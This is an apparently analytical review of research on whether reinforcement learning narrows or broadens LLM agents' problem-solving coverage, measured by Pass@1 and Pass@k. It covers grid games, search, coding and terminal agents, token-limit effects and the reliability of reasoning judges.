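The true states seem essential. When the SFT examples kept the model's own guesses about the current and next states, the agent performed worse than it did without SFT. In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced the state descriptions with a placeholder and excluded them from the training objective, so that the model still practised the format, the plans and the actions. This version of SFT brought no improvement, so SPA is unlikely to work merely because of the extra training.

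With one pass of SFT through the data, Pass@1 was 23 points lower than without SFT, and it took five passes to exceed the result without SFT. The longer training also reduced the average number of actions per game from 8.5 to 6.4.

Random actions gave poor results, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the examples should come from a policy with some sense of how to play. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they also replaced the model's reasoning with the same sentence about pushing the box to the target in every example. SFT also trains the model to reproduce the actions in the examples, so this agent learned to move at random before it began learning to win. A cleaner test would have used random games to teach only the predictions.

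The agent trained on random actions for five passes had a lower Pass@1 than the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its Pass@8 was still 50.0%, 16 percentage points higher. An agent can therefore solve a fairly wide range of tasks when given several attempts but remain unreliable on a single attempt, which is the opposite of narrowing.

Without the coordinates, SPA reached a Pass@1 of 36.3% and a Pass@8 of 40.6%. Both are higher than after ordinary training, so learning to predict helps even when the agent sees only the symbols. But its Pass@8 is below the untrained model's 47.3%. For this model in Sokoban, reinforcement learning raised Pass@8 above the untrained level only when the agent had the coordinates.

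The plan and the prediction each seemed to contribute. The version without coordinates scored 28.9% and 37.3% when it made predictions but no plans. Chen and colleagues compare these scores with the 25.6% and 34.0% of an agent that planned but didn't predict. However, that agent was the ordinary reinforcement-learning run and had received no SFT, so the two agents also differed in their training, although the paper presents the comparison as free of confounding factors.

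Right after SFT, the agent's world model predicted the next state correctly 31.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 44.4% by step 100 of reinforcement learning and then levelled off at around 47%, while the success rate kept climbing, so the agent evidently didn't need accurate predictions to win. Practice at predicting may have taught it which features of the board matter, but Chen and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open.

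### A rise until step 400, then a fall

One graph in the paper seems to contradict the main finding. It shows Pass@k on Sokoban, for k up to 1,024, rising during the first 400 training steps and falling during the remaining 600. Chen and colleagues present this as a contrast with the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, and write that their own agents show no crossover. They don't say which training run the graph comes from.

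It is most likely an SPA run. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't fit, because the paper reports that it lowered Pass@8 on Sokoban throughout training. In discussing the balance between exploration and exploitation, the project's website, spa-ai, attributes sustained high Pass@k to agents trained with SPA. An SPA run also had plenty of room to improve, since its Pass@8 rose from 36.7% after SFT to 69.5% at the end. It could also be a run with coordinates but no SFT, whose Pass@8 rose by less.

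If the graph shows SPA, it agrees with the main claim: ordinary training narrows the agent, and SPA lets it learn to solve more boards first. But the second half of the graph then shows SPA narrowing as well. Success on single attempts during training averaged about 31% between steps 301 and 500, and Pass@1 reached 59.8% in the final test, so Pass@1 was still rising while Pass@k fell. Since Pass@8 finished high, the loss was probably at larger k. (The caption says that Pass@k declines as k increases, which is impossible for a single model. It presumably means that the later checkpoints lost most at large k.)

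The graph doesn't rule out a crossover either. To rule one out, Chen and colleagues would have to compare the final agent with the original model at k = 1,024. If the curves begin after SFT, part of the early rise only recovers Pass@k lost during SFT. A Pass@k that has been falling for 600 steps might also drop below the original model's if training continued. A team that can run hundreds of attempts per puzzle would probably do better with the checkpoint from around step 400 than with the final one.

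### Harder boards and other games

If SPA teaches a model how Sokoban works, the agent should also do better on larger boards. Chen and colleagues tested an agent trained on 6×6 boards with one box on 10×10 boards with two. Its Pass@1 was 0.9% and its Pass@8 was 3.1%, compared with 0.1% and 0.8% for a baseline trained directly on the harder boards. If the test again used 256 puzzles, the Pass@8 scores mean that the agent solved eight boards at least once and the baseline solved two. Some of what the agent learned transferred, but it still failed on nearly every board.

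Learning the rules on an easy version of the task helped more when the agent then practised on the hard one. In FrozenLake, Chen and colleagues did the SFT on 4×4 boards and the reinforcement learning on 6×6 boards. The resulting agent learned faster and finished higher than agents without a world model, but finished below an agent trained on 6×6 boards in both stages. The comparison somewhat favours the world model, because the agents without one didn't get the additional examples.

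Training on Sokoban did not improve performance on FrozenLake. The Sokoban agent had a Pass@1 of 15.9% on FrozenLake, against 17.2% for the untrained model, and both had a Pass@8 of 49.2%. Training on FrozenLake itself had cut Pass@8 there to 30.7%. The Sokoban run used SPA, so the two cases aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that narrowing may be limited to the game the agent trained on.

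Larger models may transfer more of what they learn on one task to others. *Thinking by Doing* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately on Sokoban, a maze and a taxi game, using a method called WMAct that is also meant to build a world model through interaction. All three versions improved on general reasoning tests, and the Sokoban version did best on most of them. The model size, training method and tests all differ from those in the SPA experiment, so it isn't clear which explains the better transfer.

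Model size may also affect narrowing. Chen and colleagues trained models with at most 3 billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues got the opposite FrozenLake result with a larger one. Chen and colleagues tested SPA in only one realistic environment, ALFWorld, using their smallest model. SPA raised Pass@1 there from 30.4% to 52.1% and Pass@8 from 76.5% to 93.3%.

### Where the true states come from

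SPA relies on a simulator that provides the exact state of the environment. A Sokoban program stores the position of the box, so the correct state can be read directly. A web browser or a company's customer database has no such summary. The page on the screen shows only part of the state, and the rest may be on a server that the agent can't inspect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in such settings something else, perhaps another trained model, would first have to estimate the state. This is a concern because SFT on the model's inaccurate guesses did more harm than good in their own test.

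However, an agent can always observe how the environment responds to its actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) proposes a self-supervised way to improve a model's world modelling, using interaction data instead of human labels. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* tests a related idea on eight benchmarks. One of its methods, implicit world modelling, gives agents experience of how an environment responds before reinforcement learning starts. After identical reinforcement learning, agents with this early experience had higher success rates than those without it.

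This supports the idea that agents benefit from learning how an environment behaves before they learn to win in it. It doesn't yet show that the extra stage prevents narrowing outside the grid games, because a narrowing agent would also succeed more often on single attempts. To find out, researchers would need to measure Pass@k before and after training in environments where the agent learns only from what it can observe.

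## When training raises both numbers: search, coding and tool-use agents

Search, coding and tool-use agents have mostly improved on both Pass@1 and Pass@k during reinforcement learning, unlike the agents in the grid games. How much they improve depends on the turn limit, because an agent needs turns to look things up and correct its mistakes.

### More attempts or more turns

Zhai and colleagues define Pass@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, with each attempt limited to T turns. An evaluator estimates it by running n attempts with this limit and applying the usual counting formula.

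In their search tasks, T counts only the searches, not the final answer. At T = 0 the agent has to answer from memory, and the measure becomes the ordinary Pass@k of a single-turn model.

Extra attempts can't replace a search whose wording depends on a previous result, as in the earlier question about the nationality of a film's director. If the limit is one search and the model can neither recall nor guess the director's name, its success rate p is close to zero, and 1 − (1 − p)^k stays close to zero for any practical k. Allowing a second search solves the problem because the model can search for the name it found in the first.

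Real two-step questions do not always need two searches. Zhai and colleagues tested 100 of them from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose answers combine facts from two paragraphs. With 64 attempts at each question, their base model answered 3 without searching, 67 with one search, 76 with two and 77 with five. The search tool covered only ten paragraphs per question, so a single search could return the second paragraph directly. The model may also have known or guessed some of the names it would otherwise have had to look up.

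Two differences show whether the next unit of effort should go into attempts or turns. The value of doubling the attempts is Pass@(2k,T) − Pass@(k,T), and the value of one more turn is Pass@(k,T+1) − Pass@(k,T). For the base model on the two-step questions, they come to the following, in percentage points:

| Starting point | Doubling the attempts | One more search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt, no search | +0.2 | +29.6 |
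| 1 attempt, 1 search | +10.0 | +3.5 |
| 32 attempts, 1 search | +2.4 | +7.0 |
| 1 attempt, 2 searches | +8.8 | +1.7 |
| 32 attempts, 2 searches | +4.4 | −0.5 |

With one search, the base model gains more from a second attempt than from a second search. After 32 attempts, a second search helps more, because the model has already answered most of the questions it can answer with one. Zhai and colleagues advise raising the turn limit first when k is small. For the base model, this advice holds only when going from no search to one. For a version trained by SFT, it also holds for the second search, which added 13.1 points, compared with 5.5 for a second attempt.

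They also offer a proof that a higher turn limit never lowers Pass@(k,T), assuming the agent behaves the same way under both limits. An agent that succeeds within two searches would then also succeed when allowed five. But in their experiment, which used new attempts for each limit, the base model's Pass@1 on a simpler type of question fell from 31.6% with a limit of two searches to 18.6% with a limit of five. Perhaps a model with searches left keeps looking when a tighter limit would have made it answer.

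### A search agent with wider coverage

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 HotPotQA questions. Half were two-step questions, and half were comparison questions, which need two independent searches. They ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with groups of eight and a success-or-failure reward. They also trained a separate copy of the model by SFT on the same 200 questions, using one expert trajectory per question. They built these trajectories from the benchmark's notes on where the evidence is.

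They then tested all three models on 100 questions of each type and on 100 mathematics problems without a search tool. The training data contained no mathematics. Each pair gives Pass@1 and coverage at k = 64 as percentages, with up to five searches per attempt.

| | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 42.5 / 84 | 42.7 / 89 | 43.3 / 84 |
| Comparison questions | 18.6 / 82 | 39.8 / 85 | 27.8 / 86 |
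| Two-step questions | 36.3 / 77 | 27.4 / 73 | 33.5 / 81 |

Reinforcement learning raised both Pass@1 and coverage on the comparison questions. On the two-step questions, Pass@1 fell by almost three points while coverage rose by four, which is the opposite of narrowing. The base model has the higher Pass@k on these questions until about k = 4, after which the trained agent leads.

Zhai and colleagues call this a trade of efficiency for capability, and regard the gap at large k as proof that reinforcement learning can teach an agent something new. But the success is odd, because the agent ended up slightly worse at single attempts on two-step questions, even though training rewarded single attempts and half of them were on such questions.

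### Five questions gained and one lost

As calculated earlier from the paper's counts, the gain of five two-step questions and loss of one relative to the base model could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.22), while the nine-to-one split against the SFT model probably isn't (p ≈ 0.02). The data are therefore much stronger evidence that reinforcement learning beat SFT here than that it extended the base model's abilities.

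The mathematics row shows how easily such a gain can arise. The SFT model solved five mathematics problems that the base model had missed, and it still solved all the ones the base model had solved. Yet it was trained only on 200 search demonstrations, which are unlikely to have taught it mathematics.

Combining the two kinds of search question gives a more favourable result. Reinforcement learning also gained five comparison questions and lost one, which brings the total to ten gained and two lost (p ≈ 0.04). This is some evidence of a real expansion, although choosing to pool the groups after seeing the results weakens it. Comparison questions are also easier to guess, since many have only two plausible answers. Without searching, the SFT model got 67 of the 100 right at least once in 64 attempts.

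Zhai and colleagues report bootstrap intervals and conclude that the five-to-one split isn't due to sampling noise. But their method redraws each question's 64 attempts using its observed success rate, so a question with no successes stays unsolved in every redraw. Even so, the 95% intervals overlap, with two to eight questions gained and one to five lost. The trained agent's coverage also drops from 81 questions to an average of 77 in the redraws, which means several of the 81 depended on one or two lucky attempts.

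Other checkpoints show smaller gains. At step 850, the agent's coverage was 78, one question above the base model. A variant trained with a bonus for retrieving an unusual set of paragraphs also reached 78, gaining four questions and losing three relative to the base model. However, a hardware conflict ended that run early.

The comparison with SFT also has a weakness, because the two models received very different amounts of training. Zhai and colleagues attribute the nine-to-one split to the learning signal because both models trained on the same 200 questions. But the SFT model saw 200 written trajectories three times, in about 12 minutes, while reinforcement learning generated 16,000 trajectories over about 55 hours. SFT also used only one fixed demonstration per question, and might have done better with more varied examples.

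### Did the agent search in more ways?

Coverage can rise without more variety, so Zhai and colleagues also counted the distinct search sequences each model produced. A sequence is the ordered list of queries in one attempt, and sequences that differ only in capitalization or stray punctuation count as the same. In 64 attempts at a two-step question, the base model averaged 40.1 distinct sequences, the agent trained by reinforcement learning 45.5, and the SFT model 14.7.

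This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning didn't narrow the agent's searching, and it doesn't depend on a handful of questions. It may also explain the SFT model's losses. In the expert trajectories, every search was for the exact title of a paragraph with the evidence, and a model that imitates them will often repeat one query. The count is an imperfect measure of strategy because it treats two wordings of the same search as different sequences.

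They also found that 84% of the trained agent's sequences never appeared among the base model's 64 attempts. The base model varies so much that a second batch of its own attempts would probably contain many new sequences too, so without that comparison the percentage is weak evidence of new behaviour.

In all five questions the agent gained through training, the base model had found the right first paragraph but failed to use it. It rephrased the original question, wrote a query that was too specific, or picked out the wrong name. The trained agent began with nearly the same search but copied the right name into its next query.

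Zhai and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from how the agent uses what it finds, but their experiment can't confirm this. They took the searches from one model's successful attempts and had each of the two models write an answer from them, then did the same with the other model's searches. The four combinations of searcher and writer scored 10 of 77, 11 of 77, 12 of 81 and 12 of 81, which are too close to tell apart.

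### Higher Pass@k on four more tasks

Zhu and colleagues provide broader evidence. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on FrozenLake, on programming problems where the agent can revise its code after seeing test results, on tool calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and on database queries. The trained agents had consistently higher Pass@k than their base models as k increased to 128, with no sign of the crossover seen in mathematics.

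The result also held on Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic command-line tasks, and for models from two other families. Training with PPO instead of GRPO gave the same result, as did GiGPO, a GRPO variant that also compares actions taken from the same state.

The advantage shrank when the agents had fewer turns. The table shows Pass@8 (in percent) before and after GRPO, at a quarter of the turn limit and at the full limit.

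| Task and full limit | 4B, quarter | 4B, full | 8B, quarter | 8B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | 30.3 → 28.7 | 61.6 → 72.4 | 34.0 → 31.9 | 58.5 → 78.0 |
| Programming, 10 turns | 34.0 → 29.2 | 48.3 → 59.0 | 42.8 → 31.5 | 56.8 → 66.5 |
| Tool calls, 24 turns | 3.0 → 2.5 | 26.4 → 30.2 | 4.8 → 3.8 | 37.8 → 45.0 |
| Database queries, 10 turns | 23.1 → 23.1 | 33.5 → 46.0 | 29.8 → 27.0 | 40.8 → 49.4 |

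Pass@8 rose in all eight cases with the full turn limit, but with a quarter of that limit it fell in seven and stayed the same in one. Testing the larger programming agent only under the tighter limit would show an 11-point loss in Pass@8, even though the same checkpoint gained almost 10 points with the full limit.

Some tasks become impossible with so few turns. In FrozenLake, for instance, the shortest safe path may be longer than the limit. That can't explain the whole pattern, because the trained agents also lost ground on the programming and database tasks, all of which an agent can in principle solve in one turn.

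### Better after a mistake, not before one

If training improved every action, the agent should also do better with few turns. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared single actions. They collected equal numbers of intermediate states from both models' trajectories and sampled 16 next actions from each model at every state. On FrozenLake, they computed the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. On the programming tasks, they used the share of unit tests the submitted program passed.

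The trained agent's actions were better than the base model's at only 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the programming states. Its average action was no better, and if anything slightly worse. On the programming tasks, success over whole trajectories rose steadily during training while the quality of single actions declined.

For programming, the measure may underrate the trained agent. An agent with nine turns left can submit a rough draft to see which tests fail, and that draft gets a low score even if it leads to a solution. The FrozenLake measure avoids this problem because it accounts for the rest of the game.

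The order reversed after mistakes. Zhu and colleagues created error states by making a bad move in FrozenLake, or by having a smaller model damage a program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained agent chose the better action from these states 65.7% of the time in FrozenLake and 67.3% in programming. When both models continued to the end, the trained agent succeeded from 51.3% of the error states in FrozenLake and 38.5% in programming, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the base model.

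In a further test on real tool-call errors from the models' own trajectories, the trained agent corrected the failed call on its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model. This test is a useful check on the results with artificial errors.

Better recovery can produce both the gain at the full limit and the loss at the tight one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a task needs five correct steps. A careful agent gets each step right 65% of the time but can't continue after a mistake. A resilient agent gets each step right only 60% of the time but can retry a failed step, and each retry uses one turn.

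| | Careful agent | Resilient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, 5 turns | 11.6% | 7.8% |
| Pass@8, 5 turns | 63% | 48% |
| Pass@1, 10 turns | 11.6% | 83% |
| Pass@8, 10 turns | 63% | nearly 100% |

With five turns, neither agent has time to retry, so the careful agent scores higher on both measures. With ten turns, the resilient agent scores much higher, even though each of its actions is still slightly worse. Training can therefore raise Pass@k on long tasks by teaching an agent to recover from mistakes, as well as by making each step more reliable, as in the earlier ten-step example.

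### What the likelihoods can show

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the trained agent combines ordinary actions into trajectories that the base model would almost never complete. To test this on Terminal-Bench, they measured each action's negative log-probability under the base model, which is higher for less likely actions. The average was 12.20 for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

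For whole trajectories they used the cumulative log-likelihood ratio,

LLR = Σ [log π_trained(r | h) − log π_base(r | h)]

which adds up, over all turns, how much more probable the trained policy makes each response r given the history h. The sum reached about 228 for the trained agent's successful trajectories and about 26 for the base model's. The difference remained when they compared only trajectories of similar length.

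The large sum shows that the two policies write different trajectories, but not that the base model would fail to find its own solution. On average, text sampled from one model is more probable under that model than under any other, and the difference accumulates over thousands of tokens. The responses also include the agent's written reasoning, so a change in phrasing alone would increase the sum.

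The base model's value of 26 is also strange, because it seems too high. If sampling and scoring used the same temperature, this average couldn't exceed the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' success rates, which is at most 4.6 for a task that the base model solves once in 100 attempts. A possible explanation is that Zhu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 but scored at 1.0, and that training had made the policy more certain of the most common tokens. The Pass@k curves are still the better evidence that the trained agent solves more tasks.

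### Training with a changing turn limit

Ordinary training uses one turn limit throughout, which gives the agent no incentive to finish early. Zhu and colleagues' method, BudgetMix, picks a random limit for each training task, from 10% to 100% of the full limit in steps of 10%. The prompt states the limit and how many turns remain. With GRPO, all attempts in a group share the same limit. An attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward, and the rest of the training setup is unchanged.

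Averaged over the four tasks, both model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix raised Pass@8 by 7.5 points at a quarter of the limit, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters, but only about 1.3 at the full limit. At the tightest limit, GRPO had lowered the larger programming agent's score from 42.8% to 31.5%, while training with BudgetMix brought it to 45.5%.

Part of the loss under tight limits was therefore probably a habit rather than a missing skill. The ordinary agent had never trained with few turns and kept working as if it had plenty. With BudgetMix, the quality of individual actions also stopped declining during training.

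Rewards for individual actions can also help if they are accurate. On FrozenLake, exact values for each move made the agent much less dependent on a high turn limit. The tool-call tasks have no exact values, and neither PPO nor GiGPO did better than GRPO on them under tight limits. Zhu and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge of each action, but its scores weren't consistently useful across tasks.

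### Opposite results on FrozenLake

FrozenLake is the one game in which separate teams found a clear fall and a clear rise in Pass@8. Their experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Chen and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 | 49.2% → 30.7% (Qwen2.5, 1.5B) | 61.6% → 72.4% (Qwen3, 4B) |
| Model sizes | 0.5B to 3B | 4B and 8B |
| Training method | PPO | GRPO, GiGPO and PPO |
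| Attempts per map in training | 8 | 16 |
| Moves | several per turn | one per turn, up to 70 turns |
| Ice | slippery | no random slips |
| Sampling in tests | temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 | temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 |

The choice of PPO can't explain the fall, because the agents in the later experiment reached higher scores with PPO (80.0% and 85.0%) than with GRPO.

The rules on moving are a better candidate. An agent that sends one move at a time sees the result before choosing the next. An agent that sends several moves at once over slippery ice may slide off course on the first and walk into a hole on the second. If training mostly improves recovery from mistakes, it should help more in a game that gives the agent time to recover. Zhu and colleagues' results give this some support. When the turn limit was cut to a quarter, GRPO's gain of almost 11 points became a loss of nearly two,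 though the agent trained with PPO was still eight points ahead of the base model.

The models probably matter too. Qwen3-4B already solved 61.6% of its maps in eight attempts, so it started with more skill. In the earlier experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model narrowed under ordinary training, but it reached 75.0% on the same slippery ice when it had first learned how the game works. That suggests an agent is more likely to narrow if it understands the game's rules poorly, and that the rules themselves don't force it to.

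Nobody has yet separated these causes. Training Qwen3-4B on the slippery version, with several moves per turn, would show how much of the difference comes from the model, and it would take little compute by the field's standards.

### Larger coding and terminal agents

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures for a larger agent. They trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 270. Each test consisted of one greedy attempt and seven sampled ones.

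| | Greedy success | Average of the eight attempts | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.9% | 26.0% | 46.7% |
| After SFT | 35.2% | 30.2% | 51.1% |
| SFT, then rewards for correct patches only | 39.6% | – | 56.7% |
| SFT, then the full set of rewards | 43.0% | 36.0% | 60.7% |

Every stage raised every number, and Pass@8 rose from 126 issues at the start to 164 at the end. Even with the smallest possible overlap between those two sets of solved issues, the exact paired test would give p ≈ 0.02, so the overall gain is very unlikely to be luck.

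The full reward set also credits the agent for writing tests that catch deliberately broken patches, and it includes a small reward for variety among the attempts in a group. The row with rewards for correct patches only is therefore a fairer comparison with the other experiments in this section. In that row, greedy success is still more than four points higher than the SFT model's, and Pass@8 is more than five points higher.

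SFT broadened this coding agent's exploration, whereas it had narrowed that of Zhai and colleagues' search agent. Across eight attempts at an issue, the base model edited an average of 1.41 distinct places in the code, and the SFT model edited 1.98. The difference probably comes from the training examples. Mohsin and colleagues used about 22 trajectories per issue and gave extra weight to exploratory ones, while the search agent was trained on one demonstration per question.

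The gains carried over to other benchmarks. On the multilingual SWE-PolyBench, greedy success rose from 20.4% for the base model to 31.8% after both stages, and Pass@8 rose from 24.6% to 41.6%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, greedy success rose from 2.3% to 20.2% and Pass@8 from 7.4% to 22.8%, but SFT alone accounted for most of that rise. These results stop at k = 8, whereas in mathematics base models often overtook their trained versions only when k reached the tens or hundreds.

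Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent built on a much larger model, Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Average performance and the best result of several attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning, on held-out tasks and on Cursor's own benchmark. The report shows these results as curves, without a table of scores. Cursor saw no trade-off between the two measures and concludes that training improved coverage as well as reliability.

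Repeating training tasks may contribute to narrowing. Cursor's training run never used the same task twice, whereas the mathematics run in which Pass@256 kept falling went through its problems about 29 times. This is only weak evidence, because the two runs also differed in model size, tasks and algorithm.

Many reports on large agents give only average success, so they can't be used to tell whether pass@k also rose. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, another model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. Pass@1 rose on all six benchmarks, for example from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. They ran the trained model only once on each benchmark, so the base model might have solved some of the "newly solved" tasks on a second attempt. When they ran the base model on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new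 software features, it scored 26.5%, compared with 31.0% on the public leaderboard.

Mehta and colleagues used a reward that should protect coverage. It gives partial credit for each requirement met, but nothing if the agent breaks a feature that already worked. The model can therefore still learn from a group of attempts in which none fully succeeds, which it could not do under a success-or-failure reward. Without results from repeated attempts, we can't tell whether this reward raised coverage.

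*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study of terminal agents, has the same gap. Reinforcement learning raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%, but a 27-billion-parameter model's score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.9%. Coverage could still have risen or fallen if the larger model became more reliable on some tasks and less reliable on others. Zhu and colleagues trained their own terminal agents on the *Tmax* tasks and did sample repeated attempts. Both of their models stayed ahead of the base models as k grew, but neither had more than 8 billion parameters.

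## Ruling out other causes of a changed Pass@k

Pass@k can fall when an agent explores as widely as before, or rise when it explores less. Possible causes include a change in sampling temperature, a token limit that stops some attempts early, a run of lucky guesses, or an agent that no longer uses its tools. An evaluator can check for each of these, usually from existing logs or with one more round of attempts.

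### Attempts that run out of tokens

Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may write. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as a failure, even if the model was about to get it right. Training often changes how much a model writes, so the same limit can affect two checkpoints differently.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Given enough tokens, training raises the success rate from 60% to 90% on the easy tasks and from 10% to 15% on the hard ones. But the trained model writes much longer answers to the hard tasks. Under a tight token limit, it finishes 10% of those answers, while the base model finishes 80%.

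| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, tight limit | 34% | 46% |
| Pass@8, tight limit | 74% | 56% |
| Pass@1, ample limit | 35% | 53% |
| Pass@8, ample limit | 78% | 86% |

The first two rows look like a clear case of narrowing, but the model has improved on every task.

Raising the token limit can greatly increase Pass@k without any further training. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested two small Qwen3.5 models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the models reached the limit in 84% to 90% of attempts, and Pass@64 was 40.0%. With a limit of about 65,000 tokens, Pass@64 was 96.7%, a difference of 17 problems.

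Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from finishing in time. The study compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the base models they were trained from, all of which already wrote long reasoning before answering. Yang sampled eight answers to each physics and mathematics problem and split each change in Pass@1 into three parts.

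Pass@1 is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are correct. If the first share rises from 50% to 90% and the second from 80% to 85%, Pass@1 rises from 40% to 76.5%. Yang calls the part of this rise due to the first change "finishing" (0.4 × 0.85, or 34 points) and the part due to the second "reliability" (0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 points). The third part, "reach", is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the trained model did the same.

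With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change, whether a gain or a loss. Much of the gain disappeared when the base models had a higher token limit. On the problems where training had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44% at that limit, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

Sixteen of the 20 models had trained under limits that their base models rarely hit. At those limits, reliability added 3.2 points on physics, while finishing added only 0.2. Reach averaged 0.3 points over all 20 models, and no model's reach exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

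Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed the difference for five of them (3.5%). The base model got 56 more attempts at each of 121 problems and solved 87. Of the 34 left, 22 were no longer solved by just one model when Yang generated new answers from both, nine had answers that differed only in form, and three were confirmed. The other two confirmed cases were among the other 23 problems.

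The same caution applies to losses. Across 18 pairs of models at 16,000 tokens, the trained models solved 128 problems that their base models got wrong in all eight attempts, and the base models solved 153 that their trained versions got wrong in all eight. Anyone who looked only at the 153 would report a large loss of coverage.

The 3.5% probably understates what training can add, for two reasons. First, Yang's main physics set left out problems that one base model never solved, where new abilities are most likely to appear. On a harder set without this filter, two models trained with hints or partial solutions had 19 wins that they repeated in at least half their attempts, and reading the attempts confirmed 13 of them. Second, reach excludes any problem on which the base model left an attempt unfinished. For ProRL's second version, counting those problems as unsolved would raise reach to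 6.7 points.

Longer answers can also make a trained model look worse than it is if a token limit cuts them off. Three of the 20 models scored below their base models on physics at 16,000 tokens but not at the limits used in their training. Yang therefore recommends comparing models at or above the training limit and reporting the finishing rate next to Pass@1. Dropping unfinished attempts from the log is not a substitute, because hard problems tend to need the longest answers, so attempts at them would be dropped most often.

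Agents can run out of turns as well as tokens. *ModalSearcher* (2026) tracked a search agent over 110 training steps and found that as accuracy rose, the agent hit the turn limit in a smaller share of attempts and repeated fewer searches. Some of its gain may therefore come from finishing more attempts within the limit. An evaluator can check this by logging why each attempt ended and rerunning both checkpoints with a higher turn limit.

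### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a success, and luck matters more as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would get a given problem right 6% of the time with 64 attempts and 64% with 1,024. A base model that guesses more freely could therefore overtake a trained model at large k without being able to solve more problems.

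In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the reversal in mathematics. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is correct and a second model approves the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). The formula is the same as for Pass@k, except that c is the number of attempts that pass both tests. If 3 of 64 attempts have the right answer and the second model approves the reasoning in one of them, Pass@8 is 33% and CoT-Pass@8 is 12.5%.

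On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its reinforcement-learning-trained version in ordinary Pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead in CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Let q be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. In a large GRPO group, the average weight on attempts with sound reasoning is

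(1 − q)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With q = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, sound attempts get an average weight of +1.00 and faulty ones −0.43. A faulty attempt that happens to be right still gets +1.20, the same as a sound one that is right. If the model has no sound attempts on a problem, GRPO can only reinforce the lucky ones.

Researchers disagree about how common lucky answers are. Wen and colleagues read many of the base model's solutions and found that it often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports a manual check that found valid reasoning behind most correct answers. Both findings can be true, because Pass@k at large k depends mainly on problems with only one or two successes, and a small share of lucky answers can raise it a lot if they fall on those problems.

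CoT-Pass@K is only as reliable as its judge. Taşaltı and colleagues tested three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues used, on 720 correct solutions. They damaged each solution in several ways and recorded how often the judges still approved it.

| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
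| Final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer, wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the solution made no measurable difference. The two larger judges mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, and they approved a wrong answer more often when the same wrong number appeared throughout the solution. The judge used for the original result approved most wrong answers of either kind.

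This doesn't prove that the original comparison was wrong. A single altered number may look like a typing error, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps depended on it. One of their judges also didn't approve every correct answer. It approved 62% of those from Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues had tested, and 95% of those from newer models. As a result, the average gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones.

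A large k weakens the measure further, because one mistaken approval is enough to count a problem as solved. If a judge approves 10% of faulty solutions, and a problem has 50 faulty solutions that reach the right answer by luck, the judge will almost certainly approve at least one of them.

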